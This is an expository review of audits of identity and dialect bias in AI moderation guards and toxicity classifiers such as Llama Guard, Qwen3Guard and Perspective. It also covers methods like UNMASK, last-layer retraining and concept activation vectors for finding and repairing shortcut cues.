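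None of these experiments measured dialect bias in a current guard. Malik and colleagues tried Llama Guard, but it returned refusals that they could not analyse. The closest to a test of a deployed system is Sap and colleagues' check of Perspective API in December 2018. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%. Across the Founta dataset, which was gathered partly by searching for hateful terms, its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the estimated probability of African American English. Across 100,000 randomly chosen tweets, the correlation was only 0.06.

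## Mentions of identity groups in moderation systems now in use

The other well-documented cue, besides dialect, is the name of an identity group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Researchers have tested this cue in guards and commercial services now in use.

Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, first noticed the problem in its own classifiers, which gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced it to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

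Pr(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

If a classifier used only this word, the most accurate score it could give the comment would be 0.58, which is above a threshold of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.19 for "muslim" and 0.06 for "heterosexual".

To repair the classifier, Dixon and colleagues added to its training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then tested it on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic ("I hate all ..."), made by putting different identity terms into the same templates. The probability that a random toxic sentence scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The repair covered only terms from a hand-written list of 51.

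*HateCheck* (2020) turned this kind of testing into a standard set of 29 tests. Eleven of them use harmless sentences that differ minimally from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" versus "I hate immigrants". *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists one test with 126 neutral statements on the pattern "We are a group of ..." and another with 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. A classifier that fails the first of these is probably reacting to the group's name, while one that fails only the second may handle names well but miss the difference between quoting an insult and making one.

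### Flag rates in three guards and four filters

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through three guards: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which is built on the language model Mistral-7B. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as unsafe. They also ran the sentences through four filters that developers use to clean training data for language models. Two are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual terms (the Shutterstock list). The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are trained classifiers.

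To find mentions of groups, the researchers searched for words that refer to genders and nationalities. They also looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database, to get their gender and country of birth. A sentence can therefore count as mentioning a woman because it includes her name.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
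| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

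All three guards flagged transgender mentions about one and a half times as often as cisgender ones or more, and women more often than men. The pattern does not extend to every minority. Llama Guard flagged 18.9% of non-binary mentions, about the same as for men, and MD-Judge flagged 23.8%, which is fewer than for men. (The study's appendix also gives a figure of 30 to 32% for Llama Guard on non-binary mentions, which contradicts its own table.)

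Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems over-flag text about marginalised groups. However, the reported rates count all flags, not just mistaken ones, and the sentences differ from group to group. Other content in the sentences therefore needs to be checked before attributing the differences in rates to the identity terms.

### Sexual words as a rival explanation

According to the study, its group rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. That can't be exactly right, because the four filters' rates for sentences that mention cisgender people add up to only 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences had no flag. Even so, the sample is plainly not typical of the web, since nearly half of the sentences that mention men contain a word from the sexual list.

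Sexual words are also unevenly spread between the groups, and guards have good reason to react to them. Imagine a guard that pays no attention to identity. It flags a share a of sentences that contain a listed sexual word and a share b of the rest. If s is the share of a group's sentences with such a word, the guard's flag rate for the group is

rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The value of s is 0.485 for cisgender mentions and 0.768 for transgender mentions. With a = 0.886 and b = 0.013, the formula gives 43.6% and 68.3%. These match Qwen3Guard's two rates, so a guard with no identity bias could have produced them.

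Sexual vocabulary seems more likely to explain part of Qwen3Guard's gap than all of it, because a guard whose gap came entirely from that vocabulary would agree with the word list more closely than Qwen3Guard did. Stranisci and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 between Qwen3Guard and the list, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For Llama Guard, sexual vocabulary can't explain the whole gap. Even if every cisgender sentence it flagged had a listed word, an identity-blind version would flag only 34.0% of transgender mentions, while the real one flagged 38.1%. The remaining difference of at least 4 points could come from the identity terms or from some other difference in content.

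The word list can also distort the result. Stranisci and colleagues point out that lists of this kind include harmless names of body parts and some identity terms. If a listed word names a group, a guard that reacts to it has the bias in question, and the calculation above would hide that bias.

### Why 95.9% for Central America

I would put little weight on Llama Guard's rate for Central American mentions as evidence of regional bias, although it is the most striking number in the study.

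Dolma, HateBERT and the slur list caught almost none of these sentences, while the sexual word list caught 99.3% of them. Nearly all the Central American mentions in the sample therefore appear in sentences with sexual vocabulary.

Other regions follow the same pattern. Ranking the ten regions by how often the sexual list fires gives almost the same order as ranking by Llama Guard's flag rate (rank correlation 0.93). Llama Guard flagged 44.4% of mentions of Eastern Europe and 36.9% of mentions of Australia and New Zealand, but 25.8% for Southern Asia and 7.5% for Western Asia. A bias against marginalised regions is unlikely to produce that order.

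Sexual words alone cannot explain the 95.9% rate for Central American mentions. Among cisgender mentions, 48.5% of sentences contained a listed word and Llama Guard flagged 21.5% of all sentences, so it flagged at most 44% of those with a listed word. Something else must have raised the Central American rate, most likely the kind of page the sentences came from. Stranisci and colleagues quote an escort advertisement from the sample for "call girls in Hyderabad". If a few sites had filled hundreds of pages with similar advertisements for Central American cities or women, the rates would be much the same as those observed. The study's confidence intervals for group rates would not reveal such repetition because they treat each sentence as independent.

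Two easy checks would help show whether the region explains the rate. One is to count the websites the sentences came from. The other is to replace the Central American terms with French or Danish ones and run Llama Guard again. If the rate stayed near 96%, the region would explain little of it.

### What two annotators would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guards flagged. They were deciding whether to remove a document from a training collection, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. A guard decides whether a text breaks a safety policy, so these percentages are not error rates. For example, all three guards flagged the Hyderabad advertisement, while a student wanted to keep it so that sex workers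 would be represented, and both judgments are defensible.

The sample also included extra cases on which filters and guards disagreed, so it over-represents difficult sentences. The two students agreed on 85% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, because two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. The 91.3% figure covers flagged sentences of every kind, so it can't establish bias, which would require showing that guards make more mistakes on transgender mentions than on cisgender ones.

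### The same sentence with a different group

Template tests avoid most of these problems, because only the identity term changes. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five services on harmless sentences built from templates like Dixon and colleagues'. They divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate, so 1 means average and 2 means twice the overall rate. For Perspective, which returns scores, they used median scores instead of false positive rates. The table omits the fifth service, Google's. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, was given a moderation prompt.

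| Group named in the template | Perspective | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.60 | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Straight | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Disability | 2.92 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Non-white | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| White | 1.29 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 5.15 |
| Non-Christian | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Christian | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Women | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.56 |
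| Men | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.91 |

Identity terms clearly affect classifiers' decisions by themselves, but not always in the expected direction. Claude's worst result was for white people. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates, and its false positives disappeared for most groups but not for LGBT or straight people. Since both groups have high ratios, the classifier may be treating any word for a sexual orientation as sexual content, rather than reacting to the mention of a minority.

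Proebsting and colleagues also tested more than 450,000 natural texts, including comments and summaries of films and television episodes. They used a regression on all the harmless texts, including the templates, to estimate how each group affects the odds of a false positive, allowing for text length and a few other properties. For Llama Guard, a connection with LGBT people doubled the odds (a coefficient of 0.69), and a connection with a non-Christian religion multiplied them by 5.4. Yet in the templates alone, both groups had false-positive rates below Llama Guard's average. This suggests that much of the excess in natural text comes from what surrounds the group's name, such as arguments about religion and politics. The comparison isn't conclusive, because every template names some group, so the average itself may be high and a group with a below-average rate may still be flagged often.

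The categories given as reasons for the flags support the same conclusion. The services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about LGBT and straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that film plots about different groups differ in content, so the natural texts can't show that identity alone caused the flags.

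### Why audits rank the same services differently

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw during 2024. One experiment swapped a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group and subtracted the scores:

difference = score(dominant group) − score(marginalised group)

The average for "gay" was −0.24. A shift of that size would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Terms for Latin Americans usually scored lower than "white", so here too the bias did not affect every minority.

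Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also made many errors on texts about Muslims, but swapping Muslim terms for terms for dominant groups revealed no large bias. Hartmann and colleagues suggest this is because the swap left related words such as "Islam" in place. The service may instead have scored so many texts highly that changing one word made little difference, and its outputs don't show which explanation is right.

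Hartmann and colleagues then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each word contributed to each mistake. The method hides different combinations of words, records the scores, and calculates each word's average contribution. The words "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the largest contributors to OpenAI's false positives. For Google, 26 of the top 50 words named an identity. Two researchers also sorted 928 false positives by hand. The share that were neutral sentences in which the group's name seemed to be the trigger ranged from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. The researchers could see the Shapley values while sorting, so their judgments don't independently confirm the Shapley results.

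On a dataset of mostly implied hate, without slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. This is some further evidence that it depends on explicit words, although a threshold set too high for that dataset would also cause many misses.

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) audited four closed services and ranked them in almost the reverse order of Hartmann and colleagues' study from the same year. Hartmann and colleagues had found OpenAI's classifier the least biased when they swapped identity terms, and Google's the least accurate overall. Achara and Chhabra found the widest gaps between groups at OpenAI, especially for sexual orientation, and hardly any at Google.

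Achara and Chhabra's main measure, demographic parity, explains much of the disagreement. It compares how often a service flags texts about each group, whether or not the texts are toxic. A service that flags 95% of the texts about every group has perfect parity, and they note that Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others did. OpenAI's gap could come from biased errors or from comments about some orientations being toxic more often. When they raised the flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, some gaps shrank and others grew.

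### Fewer false hate labels from better instructions

Clearer instructions can reduce false positives without changing a classifier's weights or training data. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave a language-model classifier a written hate-speech policy and a "playbook", a short list of rules for difficult cases. A stronger model wrote the rules after studying the classifier's mistakes on 480 labelled posts. For each section of the policy, the classifier checks the exceptions before the rules for violations, and every rule states when it does not apply.

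The test set had 137 posts that mentioned a group and were not hateful. With the policy alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 56 of them as hate speech (40.88%). With a playbook of ten rules, it labelled 23 (16.79%). The same playbook also helped two models it had not been written for:

| Model | Policy alone | With playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40.88% | 16.79% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.91% | 33.58% |
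| GLM-5.2 | 54.74% | 26.28% |

The gains varied by group. For Gemini, false hate labels on posts about gay people fell from 9 of 29 to none, but on posts about Jewish people they fell only from 9 of 11 to 7. Overall, the playbook corrected 79 of Gemini's verdicts and made 37 correct ones wrong. On a second dataset, the model had missed most implied hate when given only the policy. The learned rules made it stricter, and false hate labels on posts about groups rose from 2 of 27 to 5.

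"Not hateful" also covers posts that are offensive without attacking a group. On the training posts about groups, every false hate label that Badhe and Tiwari credit a rule with fixing became "offensive", not "normal". An operator who blocks both categories would still have blocked those posts. Gemma and GLM did label fewer harmless posts as hateful or offensive, with the share of normal posts about groups given either label falling by 10 to 15 percentage points.

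Since the weights stayed the same, the result shows that a good part of the error depends on how a model applies the policy. It doesn't show that the model stopped using group names as a cue. A rule could make the model ignore the cue, or it could outweigh the cue without removing its effect. The model's output names a rule for nearly every post, but Badhe and Tiwari treat this as a self-report, not as proof of what caused the verdict.

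### Two causes with the same outputs

Better sampling can reduce the number of queries these audits need. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) chose the most informative texts to send to a deliberately biased classifier. They estimated the gap between groups to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. The auditor gets a more precise estimate of the gap but no more information about its cause.

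Suppose changing "straight" to "gay" in a harmless sentence raises a guard's score from 0.3 to 0.6. The guard may have an internal feature for gay people that directly raises the score. Or it may have a feature for sexual content that the word "gay" activates, because the two often occurred together in training. Neither the swap nor Shapley values can distinguish these cases, because both measure how much the word changes the score, not which internal features cause the change.

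The two cases would need different repairs. In the first, a developer could ablate the identity feature and lose little, at least under a policy that doesn't depend on which group a text attacks. In the second, ablating the identity feature would do nothing, and ablating the sexual-content feature would make the guard miss sexual material. The developer would instead need to weaken the link between the word and the sexual-content feature. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge all have public weights, so an outside auditor could check which case applies to each.

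## Finding shortcuts from the text alone: the CivilComments study

An auditor can find unsuspected shortcuts without reading a classifier's hidden states. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose possible cues, then edits texts to see which cues the classifier relies on. The method needs texts, labels and the classifier's output probabilities, and it needs the weights only for the final repair. On a toxicity dataset, it picked out identity terms without being given a list of identities. A method that reads hidden states needs more access, so to be worth using it should find something UNMASK misses or repair shortcuts better.

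### The CivilComments dataset

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released a dataset of 1.8 million comments from online forums. It defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. Crowd workers rated the toxicity of every comment and marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the comments. Because people marked the identities, the labels cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a list of identity terms would miss.

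Workers rated 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. They rated 15% of comments that mention men as toxic, and 14% of those that mention women. The labels are skewed in much the same way as those of the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied.

*WILDS* (2020) turned the 450,000 comments into a standard test. It pairs each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white) with each of the two labels to make 16 groups, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy across the 16 groups.

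### From comments to ten rules

Ravuru and Srivastava took a balanced sample of 5,000 training comments. They showed them to GPT-4o in batches of 40, without labels, and asked for surface patterns that are not essential to judging toxicity. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any text. A simple rule for insults would look like this:

`any(w in text.lower().split() for w in ["idiot", "stupid"])`

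A computer can apply such a rule to every training comment and get the same answer each time. GPT-4o proposed 1,695 rules, and removing near-duplicates left 506. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether each rule's code matched its description, and 418 passed. Merging similar rules that picked out mostly the same comments left 223.

A statistical filter then reduced the 223 rules to ten. Its main measure is the odds ratio:

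odds ratio = (toxic with cue / harmless with cue) ÷ (toxic without cue / harmless without cue)

If 60 of 2,500 toxic comments and 20 of 2,500 harmless ones contain a word, its odds ratio is (60/20) ÷ (2,440/2,480) ≈ 3.05. Ravuru and Srivastava required each rule to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant association with the label, first in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. They ranked the rules that passed by a combination of odds ratio, the share of texts with the label that the rule matches, and the share of the rule's matches that have the label, then kept the top ten.

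### From correlation to reliance

Two tests followed, both on classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves from BERT and RoBERTa. The first test compared how often a classifier wrongly answered "toxic" on harmless comments with the cue and how often it answered "toxic" when the cue was absent. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote comments with as few changes as possible, so that the rule no longer matched but the correct label stayed the same. The code confirmed that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the label still held. For each accepted edit, the researchers computed

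Δp = p(toxic | edited comment) − p(toxic | original comment)

A cue counted as a shortcut if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. All ten rules met both criteria for both classifiers.

| Rule | Change for BERT (points) | Change for RoBERTa (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
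| Terms for racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Six of the rules contain identity terms, and together they cover six of the eight identities in *WILDS*, all except male and female. Borkan and colleagues' percentages imply an odds ratio, relative to all comments, of about 4.6 for mentions of gay or lesbian people, but only about 2.0 for men and 1.8 for women. Rules about gender could therefore have passed the minimum of 1.5 but ranked too low to reach the top ten.

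The size of each change can overstate how much one cue matters, because GPT-4o removed all the cues together when a comment matched several rules. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on that rule's own effect. Removing cues together probably also explains why the rules about race and religion have such similar figures. In a stricter test on BERT, GPT-4o removed one cue and left the others in place. Nine rules passed, and the one for interjections failed.

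The toxicity probability fell by 50 points on average after the edits, so it must have averaged at least 0.5 before them, which means the classifiers already considered many of these comments toxic. The edits therefore mainly provide evidence about toxic comments that a classifier might miss once the cue is gone. The evidence about false positives comes mainly from the first test, which compares different comments and cannot rule out the effects of other differences between them.

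### Why correlation with the label is not enough

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two definitions of a spurious correlation. Some researchers hold that every simple correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. Under this definition, even "terrible" in a negative film review is a spurious cue. Researchers in the causal tradition use the term only for correlations without a direct causal explanation.

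Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews as a control. They trained BERT on two collections, IMDB and SST-2, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The statistical filter again returned ten rules for each, with average odds ratios of about 5, and nearly all the rules were based on words such as "superb" or "awful". Eight of the IMDB rules and five of the SST-2 rules matched enough reviews to be tested by editing. None of these 13 passed, although an auditor relying on the statistics alone would have reported all 20 rules as shortcuts. The average change was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

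Ravuru and Srivastava explain that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures. That is a good reason not to call them shortcuts, but it does not explain why the edits had so little effect, since removing words that a classifier depends on should change its output. More likely, the edited reviews still contained plenty of other evidence. IMDB reviews average 231 words or word fragments, and one that calls a film superb, moving and beautifully acted is still clearly positive without "superb". This explanation works less well for SST-2, where the average is 19.

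A third task gives cleaner evidence that a correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. In MNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. One rule matches pairs with "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second, and has an odds ratio of 5.4 for "contradiction". Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability of that answer by 6.8 points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data.

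### Are insults a shortcut?

The rule for insults had the largest effect, although it should be exempt under the explanation that Ravuru and Srivastava give for film reviews. Insults express toxicity much as "superb" expresses approval, and the CivilComments definition of toxicity explicitly includes rudeness and disrespect.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe features by how necessary and how sufficient they are for a label. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the correct label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to another text would produce the label. A film director's name is neither, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with the words around it. The same is true of insults. "You are an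 idiot" stops being toxic without its last word, but that word can also appear in a non-toxic text that only reports an insult.

The rule is easier to defend if UNMASK's edits preserve the label, as they are supposed to. A good classifier should still flag a comment that is toxic without the insult, so a fall of 67 points would expose a real weakness in detecting toxicity expressed in other words. But such edits are hard to write. The instructions forbade GPT-4o from replacing a cue with a synonym, so it could not turn "idiot" into "moron". If the insult was all that made a comment toxic, no edit can follow that instruction and also preserve the label. If the insult was only part of the reason, the edited comment is probably milder. Crowd workers could choose between "toxic" and "very toxic", and a classifier's probability can reasonably fall when a comment moves from "very toxic" towards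 "toxic".

A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted CivilComments edits, five for each rule, and found that 49 preserved the label. This is reassuring about the edits as a whole, but five edits are too few to judge any one rule. Even if 45% of the insult edits changed the label, a sample of five would still contain no label changes about one time in twenty.

*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) argues that a classifier's response to a word should match the word's true effect on the label, which need not be zero. The paper estimates these effects in CivilComments while adjusting for the rest of each comment. "Gay" raised the probability of a toxic label by about 22 percentage points, "racist" by 15 and "black" by 13, while "guys" had almost no effect. Bansal and Sharma consider the effect of "racist" legitimate but say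 the effects of "gay" and "black" may reflect annotator bias. The estimates cannot justify this distinction, since "gay" has the largest effect, so it depends on a judgement about what toxicity means.

UNMASK depends on the same judgement and leaves it largely to GPT-4o, which proposed insults as a shortcut despite being told to avoid patterns essential to the task. The edits are good evidence that both classifiers rely heavily on insulting words. If a policy forbids insults, auditors should report this reliance as a shortcut only if they also show that the classifiers flag harmless uses, such as quotations.

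### Retraining the last layer

The most successful repair on CivilComments comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). A classifier's last layer multiplies each number in the final hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers fixed and train a new last layer on a small dataset in which the cue does not predict the label.

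For example, the imaginary guard B, which added 4 × dialect to its logit gap, would get a new last layer trained on equal numbers of harmless and threatening texts in each dialect. Knowing the dialect would not help the layer predict the label, so its weight on dialect would fall to about 0, while its weight on threat would stay positive.

The repair can work only if the hidden state also contains the evidence the classifier should have used. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training data, 95% of the birds appeared on a matching background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on pictures with a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

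Ravuru and Srivastava built their balanced data with UNMASK's rules, so nobody had to mark identities by hand. For each rule, they sorted training comments into four groups by whether the rule matched and whether the comment was toxic, and drew the same number from each group. They then pooled the comments from all the rules.

| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
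| Ordinary training | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.84% | 72.12% |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 67.03% | 71.78% |
| Product of experts | 65.96% | 64.88% |
| Erasing feature directions | 65.41% | 64.55% |

The BERT results use the nine rules that passed the stricter test, and the RoBERTa results use all ten. Retraining BERT's last layer gave 71.84% with nine rules and 70.67% with ten. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so there is little evidence that dropping the tenth rule helped.

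Kirichenko and colleagues, who used identity labels made by people, had raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%. The final figure is close to the one reached with UNMASK's rules, although the hand-labelled version started lower and gained slightly more. Its overall accuracy also fell further, from 92.1% to 87.2%, compared with 92.6% to 91.0% with UNMASK.

### Which errors the repairs removed

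Before retraining, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, and its errors there were all toxic comments it failed to flag. The rise from 59% to 72% is therefore not evidence that BERT stopped flagging harmless comments about minorities, a fault that audits have found in several deployed moderation systems.

The balanced data would probably have reduced misses even if identity had played no part. Most comments in the original training data are harmless, so a classifier trained on them is less likely to label a comment toxic. About half of the retraining data is toxic, which makes the new last layer more likely to flag any comment. This probably caused some of the loss in overall accuracy by adding false positives.

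A comparison with simpler rules supports this reading. Ravuru and Srivastava also built groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, all of which were insults. Retraining with these groups still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8% on average, though results varied widely between runs. Filtering the single words with UNMASK's statistics first gave 68.2%. UNMASK's own rules did better than either, but a large part of the gain evidently does not require rules about identity. Retraining on data balanced only by label would show how much of the gain does require them.

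The product of experts had a different effect. This method trains BERT together with a small model whose only input is which rules match a comment, so that BERT learns less from comments the small model can already classify. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's rules with the average of three simpler sets of rules. For all eight identities, UNMASK's rules made BERT more accurate on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. Its average accuracy over the 16 groups was nearly the same. A higher toxicity threshold for comments that mention an identity would produce the same pattern, so the result is not evidence that BERT became better at telling harmless comments about a group from attacks on it.

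Last-layer retraining also leaves the cue in the hidden states, because the earlier layers do not change. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method, including on medical data, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They conclude that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Erasing feature directions

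Only one repair in the table removes information from hidden states. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE, a method for erasing a concept, to remove the directions that correspond to the rules, much as the ablation of guard B removed dialect. On CivilComments, this gained about half as much as last-layer retraining.

On other tasks, erasure greatly reduced BERT's accuracy, by about 15 points on MNLI and from 92.1% to 72.2% on IMDB. Yet editing the same cues out of the IMDB reviews had barely changed its predictions. An edit removes a few words from one review and leaves the rest intact, whereas erasure removes a whole direction from the representation of every review, and many sentiment words that no rule mentions may share that direction. A large loss of accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relied on the particular cue.

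In MNLI, negation and shared words help determine whether one sentence contradicts another. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing such necessary features from hidden states significantly hurts performance, so they would predict the damage on MNLI. Identity terms are less often necessary for judging toxicity, which may be why erasure worked better on CivilComments.

Erasing a direction from a model's hidden states can fail to remove a shortcut. Bansal and Sharma built a subset of CivilComments in which the word "kill" was a misleadingly strong sign of toxicity. BERT classified only 5.8% of the harmless comments with "kill" correctly. An older erasure method raised this to only 6.5%, while deleting the word from the text raised it to 15.2%. Other words that tend to accompany "kill" probably still raised the toxicity score. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many narrower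 features, might allow more precise removal.

### What rules over words cannot express

With UNMASK, discovery and editing for MNLI cost $9.54 in language model fees, most of it for the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stages with an open-weight model for about $3, and the candidate rules included nine of the ten final rules found with GPT-4o.

The statistics need labelled training data, which guard developers often keep private. An outside auditor could instead use the guard's own verdicts as labels and look for rules that predict them. The classifiers in the study are much smaller and older than current guards, so such an audit might find different rules from the study's ten.

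A more basic limit, which Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, is that a fixed rule over the text cannot capture topic, style or other properties that depend on meaning. African American English is hard to capture this way because it is a pattern across vocabulary, spelling and grammar. A rule can look for "finna" or "ain't", but many texts in the dialect contain neither word. None of the ten rules concerned dialect, but that is not evidence that the two classifiers were free of dialect bias. GPT-4o may never have proposed a suitable rule, or the ranking may have discarded it.

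Editing a dialect out of a comment also brings back the problem of imperfect matched pairs. GPT-4o can delete an interjection without changing the rest of a comment, but it cannot remove a dialect without rewriting most of the sentence. If a guard has an internal dialect feature, ablating that feature would avoid the rewriting.

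## Testing a named concept inside a toxicity classifier

Word-based rules capture dialect and tone poorly, but an auditor can still collect examples of them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned examples of a concept into a direction in a model's hidden states, which they called a concept activation vector. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, used these vectors to test whether a toxicity classifier treats praise and criticism the same way regardless of the group they concern.

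### From examples to a score

1. The auditor collects examples of the concept, such as texts in African American English, and a set of random texts.
2. The auditor runs both sets through the model and records their hidden states at one layer.
3. The auditor trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of hidden states. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector, v.
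4. For each text x in a test set, the auditor calculates how fast the logit z of the class would change if the hidden state h moved slightly along v, and counts how often it would rise.

S(x) = ∇z(h(x)) · v

score = (number of texts with S(x) > 0) / (number of texts)

The gradient ∇z gives how fast the logit rises with each entry of the hidden state. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always pushes towards the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

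For a small example, take a third imaginary guard, C, with the same hidden states (threat, dialect) as guards A and B:

Guard C: z_yes − z_no = 2 × threat + 4 × dialect × (1 − threat) − 2

Suppose the concept examples have hidden states (0.5, 1) and (2, 1), and the other texts have (0.5, 0) and (2, 0). The boundary then lies at dialect = 0.5, which gives v = (0, 1). Moving along v changes guard C's logit gap at a rate of 4 × (1 − threat).

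| Threat in the text | S(x) | Counted as a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2.0 | −4.0 | No |

The score is 3/4 = 0.75. It doesn't reflect the size of each effect, and here the only fall is larger than any rise.

Any two sets of texts will produce some vector, even if they differ only by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random examples, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Guard A, whose output does not depend on dialect, shows why one run is not enough. If the vector happens to be (0.05, 1), every S(x) is 0.1 and the score is 1, but if it happens to be (−0.05, 1), the score is 0. Over many runs the average is near 0.5, and the t-test correctly detects no effect.

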